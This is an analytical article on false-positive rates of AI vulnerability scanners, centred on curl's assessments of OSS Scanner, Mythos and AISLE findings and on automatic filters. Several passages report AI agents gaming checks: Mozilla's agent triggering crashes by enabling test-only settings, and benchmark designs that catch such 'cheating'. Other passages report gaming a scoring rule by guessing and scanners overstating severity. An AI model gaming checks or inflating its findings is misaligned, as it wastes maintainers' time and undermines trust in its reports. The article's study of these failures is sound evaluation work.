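The US defence research agency DARPA penalised false reports in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs, most of which contained flaws planted by the organisers. The systems earned points for inputs that made a program crash, for patches, for judging whether other tools' warnings were correct, and for matching findings that concerned the same flaw.

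The organisers multiplied a system's points on each challenge by an accuracy term, which AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines as

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by all accurate and inaccurate ones. Crash inputs that didn't work counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing and wrong verdicts on warnings. The guide's stated aims were to reward accuracy and to cancel out any points that a system might gain by guessing.

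| Accurate submissions (r) | Submissions to check per accurate one | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 2 | 94% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 87% |
| 15.5% | 6.5 | 49% |
| 5% | 20 | 19% |

The fourth power keeps the penalty tiny until most submissions are wrong. When accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, the recipient does twice as much work per true finding, but the sender loses only 6% of its points. The organisers wanted to discourage spam without deterring teams from trying new techniques, as Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*.

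Under this rule, a system could sometimes raise its score by guessing. Suppose a system has earned 20 points on a challenge with ten accurate submissions and no inaccurate ones. It then submits ten guesses, of which one is right and earns two points. Its score rises to 21.1, even after the penalty for the nine wrong guesses. If it instead submitted twenty guesses and only one was right, its score would fall to 18.5.

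The penalty still dropped the team from the security company Theori from second place to third. Theori lost 16.3 of its 227 points, more than any other team, and finished on 210.7. Trail of Bits, another security company, lost only 0.6 and finished on 219.4. Theori's inaccurate submissions therefore cost it $1.5 million, since second prize was $3 million and third prize was $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025).

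If a system submitted several working crash inputs for the same flaw, the duplicates didn't count as inaccurate. One team's system generated more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Submitting them all wouldn't have reduced its accuracy, but a maintainer who received them would have had to work out that they all showed the same flaw.

DARPA's organisers could easily apply the rule because computers did most of the judging, running each input to see whether the program crashed and testing each patch against the known flaws. A project like curl would have to check a report by hand before it knew whether to impose a penalty, so the penalty could save its maintainers time only by discouraging people from sending bad reports.

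## Vulnerability, ordinary bug or error: how definitions change the score

Unlike the automatic judges in the AI Cyber Challenge, curl's maintainers have to decide whether a real defect threatens anyone's security. In November 2026 they judged 45 vulnerability claims from one AI tool. The tool's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true positives and 91% if any real defect does.

### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities in curl

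The tool was OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Its reports go to maintainers "without human review or triage", according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, and Anthropic warns that some may be wrong. Because nobody at Anthropic removes weak reports first, the maintainers' verdicts measure the scanner's own precision fairly directly.

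Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, signed the project up at the end of October. On 5 November the team received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. The scanner had already separated out another 23 findings as ordinary bugs. Each of the 45 reports came with a reproducer, and many came with a patch. Stenberg published the team's initial verdicts on 18 November.

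| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards | 1 | 2% |

The backwards report identified correct code as the flaw, and its suggested patch would have given curl the vulnerability the report warned about. The three reports of things that weren't bugs would only have wasted the maintainers' time.

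The scanner did better or worse than curl's other reporters depending on the definition used. Slightly more than 11% of the reports curl had received earlier in 2026 described vulnerabilities, so by that measure the scanner was a little below average. But only about half of those earlier reports described any real problem, compared with 91% of the scanner's. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

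The 91% also leaves out the 23 findings that the scanner labelled ordinary bugs, which the team hadn't yet analysed. If all 23 are real, 64 of the 68 findings (94%) describe a real defect. If none are, 41 do (60%).

Maintainers may not welcome even a list of real defects. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, and eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later scans found equally trivial flaws.

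### Anthropic's own check of 97 findings

Anthropic had published much better figures for an early version of the scanner. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that maintainers can fix it before it becomes public. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

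That is a precision of 88% if duplicates count against the scanner and 99% if they don't. The model analysed the duplicates correctly, so 99% better describes its reasoning, but a maintainer who has to recognise and close them would care more about the 88%. Anthropic's public dashboard uses the more generous approach, including duplicates and findings marked "won't fix" in its "true positive rate", according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

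The most tempting comparison, 88% against 11%, sets two different definitions side by side.

| What counts as true | 97 findings in 48 projects | 45 findings in curl |
|---|---|---|
| Any real defect, including duplicates | 99% | 91% |
| A finding that meets Anthropic's disclosure criteria | 88% | Not given |
| A vulnerability that the maintainers accept | Not given | 11% |

Only one row has figures for both results, and the scanner did well on both. The difference between 99% and 91% is also uncertain, because it comes from one error in the first group and four in the second.

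### Why so few of curl's 45 held up

Severity probably explains most of the gap between 88% and 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner's reports can overstate severity, which matters most for low-severity findings. If a scanner rates every finding one level too high, a finding it rates high is really medium and still a vulnerability, but one it rates low isn't a vulnerability. Something close to this happened at curl, where the medium finding became a low one and 36 of the 44 low findings became ordinary bugs. None of the 45 would have qualified for Anthropic's check, so the check couldn't have measured how the scanner performs on minor flaws.

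curl is also a difficult target because so many people have already searched it. In May 2026 Stenberg estimated that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. In October the security company AISLE completed what Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, called the project's fifth official external audit. All this searching could well explain why the scanner found nothing that it rated above medium.

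Heavy auditing is a weaker explanation for the shortage of low-severity vulnerabilities, because other people were still finding plenty. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, sent only ten days after the previous release, mentions thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next one. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg. Heavy auditing should make defects rarer and so raise the share of findings that describe nothing real, but only four of the 45 findings did. It would not turn vulnerabilities into ordinary bugs.

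curl's recently raised bar for low-severity vulnerabilities accounts for some of the gap, as Stenberg himself cautioned. In April 2026, outsiders' reports contained about one confirmed vulnerability for every two ordinary bugs. If the team had divided the scanner's 41 real defects in the same proportion, it would have confirmed about 14, a precision of 31%. That is nearly three times the actual figure, but to reach 88% the team would have had to accept 39 or 40 of the 41. The April reports may also have described more serious flaws, in which case the change of bar made less difference than this.

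The judges also differed. The penetration testers decided whether findings met a finder's criteria for sending a report, while curl's maintainers decided whether the flaws endangered curl's users. The maintainers knew the program's intended behaviour far better than an outside tester could, and they had to do the work that follows a confirmation. It is hard to say how much these differences mattered, because nobody has had both groups judge the same findings.

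Maintainers don't always judge reports more harshly than testers do. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, since an engineer can verify those right away. He didn't say how many reports were accepted or rejected, so their precision can't be calculated from his comments.

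### Mythos and its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

curl's results with other AI tools depend on definitions just as much. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for immediate public release. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation, but after weeks of delay someone who already had the model scanned curl for him instead.

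The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to its notes on method, the model had rechecked each candidate against the source code before recording it, but nobody at curl had yet seen the findings. After several hours, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and Stenberg called them false positives. Precision was therefore 20% if only vulnerabilities count and 40% if ordinary bugs count too.

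The model did much better with findings it hadn't called vulnerabilities. The report described about twenty bugs in all, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. Mythos seems to have been good at finding errors in code but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. Five claims are too few to establish that, but OSS Scanner's results six months later suggest the same.

### AISLE's six to zero

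On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that curl had three CVEs pending and that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no further findings. AISLE then ran its own system on curl. The next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29", before his team had finished reviewing the 29 reports. Six of them became low-severity CVEs in the 2 September release. That same day, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) gave the result as "six to zero".

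Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, had a fair point about the test. Stenberg had published the rival tools' score of zero before AISLE sent its reports, and curl's maintainers decided which findings deserved a CVE. AISLE found flaws the other tools had missed.

The score is weaker evidence of which tool is better in general, because earlier scans with the rival tools had already helped curl fix many flaws, which no longer counted for any tool. AISLE's advantage also didn't last. In November, three weeks after AISLE's audit appeared, OSS Scanner found five vulnerabilities in curl. Anthropic lists Mythos among the models behind that scanner, so the August result of zero probably reflected how that particular search was set up, or the version of the model, as well as what the model could find.

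Fort's article doesn't give the outcomes of the other 23 reports, and AISLE's later accounts of them conflict. On its customer page about curl, AISLE counts one false positive and describes the rest as valid, low-level bugs. That makes six vulnerabilities, 22 ordinary bugs and one error. The page attributes another 18 CVEs in curl's October release to a later audit that Stenberg requested. But in a press release of 14 October, AISLE (2026) wrote that 28 of the 29 findings were valid, "with six CVEs addressed in cURL's previous release, and another 18" in the October one. Read literally, this means that 24 of the 29 findings were vulnerabilities.

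Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 September that the team had paused its assessments a few days before the September release to concentrate on shipping it. Most of the reports still in the queue came from AISLE, and the team already knew that some were true vulnerabilities. Some of the 23 may therefore have been undecided when Fort published his score and may have received CVEs later. But the queue could also have contained AISLE reports from outside the original 29, so the email doesn't show which account is right.

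AISLE's precision on vulnerabilities could thus be anywhere from 21% to 83%. On real defects it is 97% in either account. For a company that wanted to impress maintainers, 28 valid reports out of 29 would have made a better headline than six to zero. (The customer page also mentions "29 valid findings" from 2025. Those are a different batch, made up of 24 proposed code changes and five CVEs.)

### A week of work by Trail of Bits

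In June 2026, a Trail of Bits engineer finished a week of examining curl's code as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. The work, which Stenberg presumed involved OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues of varying severity. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June, curl was by then treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, and the others were a mix of unclear documentation, bugs and "a few false positives".

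One out of 22 is 5%, but that isn't a fair precision figure for vulnerability claims, because Stenberg didn't say that the engineer had called all 22 items vulnerabilities, and the team had had the list for only about a week. A figure for real defects would require deciding whether documentation problems count. If a manual describes a function so poorly that programmers may use it unsafely, a reviewer has found a real problem even though the code is correct.

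| Scan of curl | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 (claimed vulnerabilities only) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits and OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 by 12 June | Not given | Not given |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 to 24 | 4 to 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Most real defects in curl seem to be ordinary bugs, whoever finds them. AISLE found 35 CVEs and 160 other bugs in about a year, so 18% of its valid findings were vulnerabilities. The share was 12% for OSS Scanner and about 20% for the reports curl received earlier in 2026. These comparisons are rough, partly because AISLE's total includes bugs that only affect performance. If about one real defect in five is a vulnerability, a tool that labeled every defect a vulnerability would be wrong about 80% of the time, even if every defect it reported was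 real.

### What makes a bug a vulnerability

To recognise an ordinary bug, a reviewer needs to know what the code should do. Recognising a vulnerability also requires knowing who could trigger the bug and whether that would let them do harm they couldn't already do. The source code alone often doesn't contain this information.

Many internet protocols mark the end of a command with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed. If a program lets a stranger choose a username and passes it to curl unchecked, the stranger could include those characters and perhaps insert an extra command. Security researchers call this CRLF injection, and an AI model reading curl's code could reasonably flag the missing check. But curl guarantees almost no cleanup of its input. Its disclosure policy treats the ability to send unusual characters as a feature, and programs that shouldn't send them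 have to remove them first. If curl were documented as filtering out those characters, the same code could be vulnerable.

The policy, as it stood in late November 2026, has a long list of problems that the team usually doesn't accept as vulnerabilities. These are some of them:

| Problem | curl's reason for not counting it |
|---|---|
| A malicious server makes curl crash, with no worse effect | The server could already stall or flood the user, and applications should cope with crashes |
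| curl leaks a small amount of memory | Long-running programs already need to handle growing memory use |
| A program uses curl's functions in an undocumented way | curl guarantees security only for documented use |
| An attacker tricks someone into running a harmful curl command | The attacker could have them run a much worse command |
| A low or medium-severity flaw affects only releases more than three years old | The team doesn't have time |

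Most of these reasons concern what an attacker gains, but the last one is about workload. Curl's team will close a report of a flaw in a four-year-old release without acting on it, even if the flaw is exploitable on a device that still uses that release.

Projects differ in which bugs they count as vulnerabilities, so a precision figure measured under one policy doesn't apply under another. Under curl's policy, for example, a small memory leak or a null pointer error that only causes a crash would usually count as an ordinary bug. Applying that policy to Li and colleagues' comparison of eleven tools would lower the tools' precision on these two types of flaw, even though their findings would be the same.

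curl's severity levels leave room for judgement as well. The team uses four levels and refuses to use CVSS, the common numerical scale, which it considers broken. Other organisations publish CVSS scores for curl's vulnerabilities anyway.

| Level | What the flaw is like |
|---|---|
| Low | Very hard or unlikely to trigger, perhaps because it needs exact timing or rare options |
| Medium | Easier to trigger than a low one, but usually serious only if something else also goes wrong |
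| High | Serious in itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to exploit |
| Critical | Lets a remote attacker easily take over a system in a common configuration, with no action by the user |

There is no definition of how unlikely a flaw must be to rate below low severity. Stenberg says the team often looks back at how it judged recent cases. That keeps its decisions fairly consistent from month to month, but they would be hard for an outsider or a scanner to predict.

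### Who benefits from a high or low bar

An overloaded team has a reason to accept fewer reports as vulnerabilities, because each confirmed vulnerability needs a CVE and an advisory, and everyone who distributes curl then has to respond. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that he personally aimed to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder" if they didn't hurt any users or existing applications.

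His argument for a higher bar is separate from the workload. AI models can try almost endless combinations of curl's options, and many of the resulting reports involve combinations that nobody is likely to use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so a programmer would notice it long before an attacker could exploit it. Issuing a CVE for such a flaw makes work for thousands of people without protecting anyone.

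The weakness of this argument is that curl's maintainers can't see most of the programs that use curl. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, many of them inside commercial products, and a combination that looks absurd to its developers may be in use somewhere. If the maintainers wrongly call a vulnerability an ordinary bug, they will still fix it, because they fix every bug they know about. But people who install only security fixes may never get that fix. For example, Stenberg's paying customers can get three old curl releases with later vulnerability fixes added, and these might not include the fix for a flaw the team had classed as an ordinary bug.

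The CVE system limits how far a project can raise its threshold for counting a bug as a vulnerability. curl's team discussed dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it. If the team refused a CVE for an actual vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and someone else would assign one.

Companies that sell AI security tools benefit from a loose definition of a vulnerability, because every accepted flaw, however minor, adds to their total. *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl, Including Oldest Issue Ever* (AISLE, June 2026) promoted the company's count as more than twice that of the nearest rival platform. The company's October press release led with its 75% share of the CVEs in curl's latest release and a total of more than 500 across all projects. AISLE's reports have been useful to curl, and Stenberg praised them as detailed, accurate and the work of skilled people.

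When curl issues the CVEs, a company can't raise its own total just by calling more bugs vulnerabilities. An automatic scanner's email has no such check, and "45 security vulnerabilities" sounds much more urgent than 45 possible defects. Overstating also has a legitimate purpose, because maintainers may leave a real vulnerability for months if it is labeled an ordinary bug, while an ordinary bug labeled a vulnerability only wastes some of their time. But maintainers have too little time for this to be a good trade.

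Maintainers could settle some of these disagreements before a scan begins. Those who enrol in OSS Scanner can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as potentially malicious and how to rate severity, according to Help Net Security. A project with a policy like curl's could use this to rule out small memory leaks and simple crashes, but would find it harder to write a rule for combinations of options that nobody would use.

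### Assessing minor reports in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low and medium-severity reports in its public issue tracker, where outsiders can see and dispute how the team separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The team made the change after a week in which about ten new reports arrived each day. High and critical reports stay private on HackerOne, but they are rare. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

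Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer first labels each new report "vuln:ASSESS". Anyone can then comment on whether it describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. When the team reaches a verdict, it changes the label to "vuln:NONE", "vuln:LOW" or "vuln:MEDIUM". Anyone who disagrees can ask for a reassessment if they have a convincing argument. The maintainers decide whether the argument is convincing, so this isn't independent review, but they have to give their reasons publicly.

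Stenberg entered all 45 of OSS Scanner's findings in this tracker. A reader who thinks curl defines vulnerabilities too strictly can apply a different definition to them and recalculate the precision. Readers can't do the same with Anthropic's total of 85 out of 97 without the individual findings. The verdicts on curl's 45 findings can change if someone successfully objects, so the 11% figure is as of 18 November 2026.

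Calculating curl's rates from the labels alone gives a misleading answer because "vuln:NONE" doesn't separate real bugs from mistakes. The label covers reports with no security consequence and reports of flaws too slight to count as low severity. The scanner's 36 ordinary bugs and four errors all belong under it, so counting labels would give five vulnerabilities and 40 apparent failures.

HackerOne's records have also become harder to interpret. The curl team asks anyone who submits a low or medium-severity report there to resubmit it on GitHub, and closes the original as "informative". That status usually meant an ordinary bug in curl's earlier statistics, but after 26 October it can also mean a vulnerability that the team later confirmed elsewhere.

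## Automatic checks that remove false reports before anyone sees them

Every report in curl's public tracker still needs a person to judge it. If software could reject false reports before anyone saw them, a model's false-positive count would matter much less. Heelan made this argument in the comments under his post on o3, replying to a reader who had objected to the idea that language models reason about code. He said the models can be useful whether or not they reason, because anyone with a way to verify a model's answers can filter out the bad ones, even if the model "generates 99% nonsense". He compared the model to a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, and which is useful even though most of those inputs do nothing.

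Anthropic's researchers have since reported results that support him. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that tools for detecting memory errors "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". When they tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, they reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. (A run of 112 without a mistake is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.)

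The argument needs a checker that rejects nearly everything false. It also says nothing about real flaws that the checker rejects by mistake.

### How a filter changes precision

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is true, and that a filter keeps a share *k* of the true ones and lets through a share *f* of the false ones. Then

precision after filtering = k × p / (k × p + f × (1 − p))

If 2% of 1,000 candidates are true, roughly the ratio in Heelan's larger test, a filter with *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01 passes 16 of the 20 true candidates and about 10 of the 980 false ones. This raises precision from 2% to 62%. If each check takes a person three hours, the human work per real flaw found falls from 150 hours to about five. But the filter also discards four of the 20 real flaws, and precision doesn't measure that loss.

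The next table keeps *k* at 0.8 and varies the share of false candidates that get through.

| False candidates let through | Precision if 2% of candidates are true | Precision if 1% are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 89% |
| 1% | 62% | 45% |
| 5% | 25% | 14% |

As Heelan argued, the model's error rate has no effect on precision if the filter is perfect. If the filter lets any false reports through, precision also depends on the share of the model's reports that are false. When that share is 99%, a filter that removes 99% of the false reports and keeps every true one still leaves about as many false reports as true ones.

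### Running a reproducer under a memory-error detector

The most widely used detector, AddressSanitizer, adds checks to a program when a developer compiles it. If the program then touches memory outside a reserved block, or memory it has already released, the detector stops it and prints the chain of function calls that led there. This check requires a reproducer and a copy of the program built with the detector. A candidate passes if the detector reports an error. The invented HTTP/3 crash reported to curl would have failed this check.

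A faulty test can also cause a crash. A library has no program of its own to run, so a tool often has a language model write a small test program that calls the library's functions. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a system that reruns each crash on the project's unmodified code and confirms it only if the memory error occurs inside that code. This rule excludes crashes in the test program, but it doesn't exclude crashes that the test program causes inside the library.

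*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video encoding library libaom. A test program declared that its image stored colour at full resolution but reserved only a quarter of the necessary memory for each colour layer. The encoder read the amount of data the declared format required, which took it past the end of the reserved memory. AddressSanitizer correctly reported a buffer overflow several function calls deep inside libaom, although the bug was in the test program. PromeFuzz, an older tool that uses a model to judge crashes from the chain of calls and a summary of the library's documentation, accepted this as a library bug.

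Such mistakes are common. Lyu and colleagues ran their tool FuzzAgent and three others on 20 libraries, then checked by hand the crashes that each tool had labelled as library bugs.

| Tool | Crashes labelled as library bugs | Real library bugs | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20% |

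The researchers judged their own tool, but maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of its 102 bugs. FuzzAgent seems to do better because it inspects the values in memory at the crash and looks up the rules for using them. Most of its 26 errors came from missing a rule in a library's documentation or misjudging the cause.

Anthropic's agents tested suspected vulnerabilities by running the actual project, whereas these tools called library functions directly, sometimes in ways the library doesn't allow. That difference probably explains the gap between these results and Anthropic's 112 out of 112.

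Mozilla has had results close to Anthropic's. It built a system around Claude Mythos Preview that led to 271 security fixes in its browser, Firefox 150. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead puts the number of false positives at fewer than 15, which would be at most 5% of the findings. Most arose because the agent had changed some condition to trigger the problem, such as by switching on a setting meant for testing. Grinstead also explained that the system tells the agent to keep working until AddressSanitizer reports a problem. That persistence must uncover real flaws, but it also makes artificial crashes more likely where no real flaw exists.

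A further check can catch some of these. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a system for testing JavaScript engines, which run web pages' code in a browser. Its last agent reruns each demonstration and looks for signs of cheating, such as an option that turns off a security feature or a function that exists only for debugging.

An attacker may be unable to trigger even a real memory error. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, and someone could trigger seven of them through the library's own command-line tools, with a crafted file or command. The other 14 may be reachable through some other program, but the crashes don't prove it. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers rate many memory errors as high severity from AddressSanitizer's output alone, because they would rather fix a harmless bug than misjudge a dangerous one. Under curl's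 policy, a bug would usually count as ordinary if its reproducer showed nothing worse than a crash.

The detector also misses flaws that don't involve memory. If a program doesn't check permissions and shows one user another user's files, it keeps running normally.

A crash test can confirm only the flaws that someone manages to trigger. *Veritas* (2026) compared tools on 20 known vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The fuzzer AFL++ would win a comparison based on false positives alone, because it produced none, but it found only 10% of the flaws. Veritas, which has a language model propose flaws and then tests them by running the program, found 90%, with two false positives observed.

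### Requiring a working demonstration

A flaw that causes no crash can still have a visible effect. The finder can ask for an attack that does something forbidden, such as logging in without a password or reading a secret file that the tester planted, instead of one that causes a memory error. A candidate passes if the attack works. This check needs a running copy of the program and a precise definition of success.

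Defining success for an automatic checker can be difficult. Firefox runs the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what an attacker can do after taking it over. To test for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets the model rewrite Firefox's own code, provided that the rewritten code runs only inside the sandbox. This is fair because this kind of attack assumes that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process. If the rewritten code ran anywhere else, the demonstration would be worthless. The checker has to enforce this distinction, and somebody who understands the program has to specify it.

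A demonstration can also succeed by relying on a different flaw from the one under test, as a tenth of the claimed successes did in an early run of OpenAI's kernel search.

The more serious problem is that some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. OpenAI's agents couldn't reproduce about a quarter of their kernel candidates, though TechRadar attributed only 3% of those failures to incorrect analysis. If the other 97% of failures were real flaws, the check kept only about 75% of the real flaws.

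### Asking a second model

A second model can review a claim that can't easily be tested by running code. It receives the report, usually with the code or other evidence, and the claim passes if the model accepts it. False claims survive when the second model misreads the code the same way as the first, or when the evidence is genuine but doesn't support the conclusion.

Carlini and colleagues use such a review as their last automatic step. They give Mythos Preview a finished bug report and ask it to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". The second adjective matters, because the purpose is partly to remove bugs that are real but affect almost nobody. (Human reviewers then validate the reports before Anthropic sends them.)

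How strict a reviewer should be depends on what happens after its verdict. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) instructs a reviewing model to reject a candidate only when it is completely certain the report is false, and to pass the rest to another agent that tries to build a demonstration. A failed attempt does little harm, but a wrongly rejected flaw is lost. A reviewer whose verdict goes straight to maintainers has reason to be stricter.

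*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) measures how much a second model helps. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for security training, 20 times. In half the runs, a second model reviewed the findings and ordinary code enforced its verdicts. Median precision was 47% with the review and 35% without it. In a follow-up of 40 runs on two practice targets, the fixed rules in the code removed no false positives on their own, so the improvement came from the second model. The full system kept 94% of the candidate findings that were real.

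If the reviewer kept the same 94% of true findings in the first experiment, the filtering formula implies that it also let through more than half of the false ones. These figures are provisional because a model from the same family labelled the findings as true or false, and a human check was still pending.

### Merging duplicates

Large searches find the same flaw repeatedly, so most systems group candidates that look alike, often by comparing the chains of function calls behind each crash, and keep one from each group. ProteusFuzz recorded 313,437 crashes in the test described above, and merging and triage reduced them to 439. Merging leaves far fewer candidates to read, but it doesn't test whether those candidates are real flaws. It can also count one flaw several times if it crashes the program in different places, or combine two flaws that crash it in the same place.

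It also matters whether a check runs before or after detections are grouped. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied Burp Suite, a scanner that sends attack attempts to a website and examines the responses. On two practice sites, the scanner made 91 detections and grouped them into about 30 alerts. A model that gives one verdict per alert can't remove a false detection without also removing any true ones in the same group.

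The paper's percentages imply that 21 of the 91 detections were false and 70 were true. When the model judged whole alerts, it removed nine false detections and 25 true ones. It did better when it judged each detection separately with the best prompt, removing ten false detections and 16 true ones. But it still removed more true detections than false ones, and precision rose only from 77% to 83%.

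### Measured filters and the flaws they discarded

Two larger studies also counted both kinds of error. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent on 433 warnings from the company's own code scanner. Staff had already judged 328 of them false. The best filter, LLM4PFA, extracts the conditions required for the bug to occur, then uses a language model to check whether they can all be true at once.

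*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three agent programs, each with three models, on two samples of 50 warnings from real projects and on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs with planted flaws.

The last column of the table is a calculation rather than a test result. It applies each filter's measured *k* and *f* to candidates of which only 2% are true.

| Filter and test | True before | False removed | True lost | Precision after | Precision if 2% were true |
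|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o, Tencent | 24% | 98% | 25% | 93% | 43% |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4, Tencent | 24% | 94% | 12% | 83% | 23% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, OWASP | 52% | 94% | 22% | 93% | 20% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, real Java code | 38% | 93% | 67% | 75% | 9% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat, real Java code | 38% | 39% | 0% | 50% | 3% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, real C and C++ code | 56% | 95% | 4% | 96% | 30% |

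None of these filters would reach even 50% precision on candidates as poor as o3's in Heelan's larger test. They work well on ordinary scanner warnings partly because a quarter to a half of those warnings were true to begin with. (At Tencent the real share was lower. Du and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the scanner's warnings were false before they excluded incomplete records.)

The fourth row shows why a removal rate should be reported with a loss rate. Xiong and Zhang report that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false positives in real Java code. The combination of agent program and model that achieved this also discarded 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. The same agent program running DeepSeek Chat discarded none of the real flaws but kept most of the false warnings.

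The share of real flaws that a filter discards depends heavily on the type of flaw. On the OWASP programs, SWE-agent discarded about 1% of the real SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws (hashing turns data such as a password into a scrambled string of characters). The agent could follow an attacker's input through the code, but it often dismissed poor cryptography as a departure from best practice rather than a vulnerability. Crash tests don't catch these flaws either, so a system that combines the two checks could miss nearly all of them and still report excellent precision.

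The best result in the table, for C and C++ code, comes from 50 warnings, some of which concerned unused variables or suspicious comments. A warning counted as "true" if it was accurate, even if it did not describe a vulnerability.

Du and colleagues make a strong case on cost. Tencent's staff spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, while the automatic filters cost at most 12 cents per warning. The researchers also suggest that LLM4PFA with the DeepSeek-R1 model could replace at least one round of human review "without compromising reliability". That is hard to accept, since this version discarded 14% of the real bugs. Tencent currently has a second person recheck every warning that the first reviewer dismisses, to avoid such losses.

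A filter can also look more effective on the examples its designers studied than on other results. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, examined 500 false positives from CodeQL by hand and rewrote its search rules to exclude the patterns they found. The new rules removed 82% of those 500 but only 16% of all the results from the same searches. They kept seven of the eight known true positives (88%), a sample so small that losing one more would have lowered the share to 75%.

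Using two filters in a row can improve precision, but the gain depends on how often both make the same mistakes. If each filter keeps 80% of the true candidates and lets through 1% of the false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, precision rises from 2% to 99%, though the two together discard 36% of the real flaws. In practice, their mistakes are probably related. In Xiong and Zhang's test, three conventional scanners wrongly flagged the same 710 safe programs.

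### What precision after filtering describes

Precision measured after filtering reflects the whole system, including the model, the checks and the people who defined success, so it isn't a good guide to the model's own error rate. Mozilla had older models read code without running it and found that false positives made the approach impractical at scale. It credits the later improvement to both better models and better ways of using them, so the low error rate on Firefox can't be attributed to Mythos alone. Someone using the same model to look for missing permission checks, with no equivalent of AddressSanitizer, should expect a different rate.

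Even with the same checks, a newer model can reject more false reports. Lyu and colleagues reran 20 of FuzzAgent's false positives with a newer model, and it correctly rejected 14 of them.

Real flaws that the checks discard are harder to notice than false reports, because nobody receives a report to complain about. The losses in the table are known only because people had already labelled every warning. In a live search, the finder would have to pay someone to review a sample of the rejected candidates to estimate these losses.

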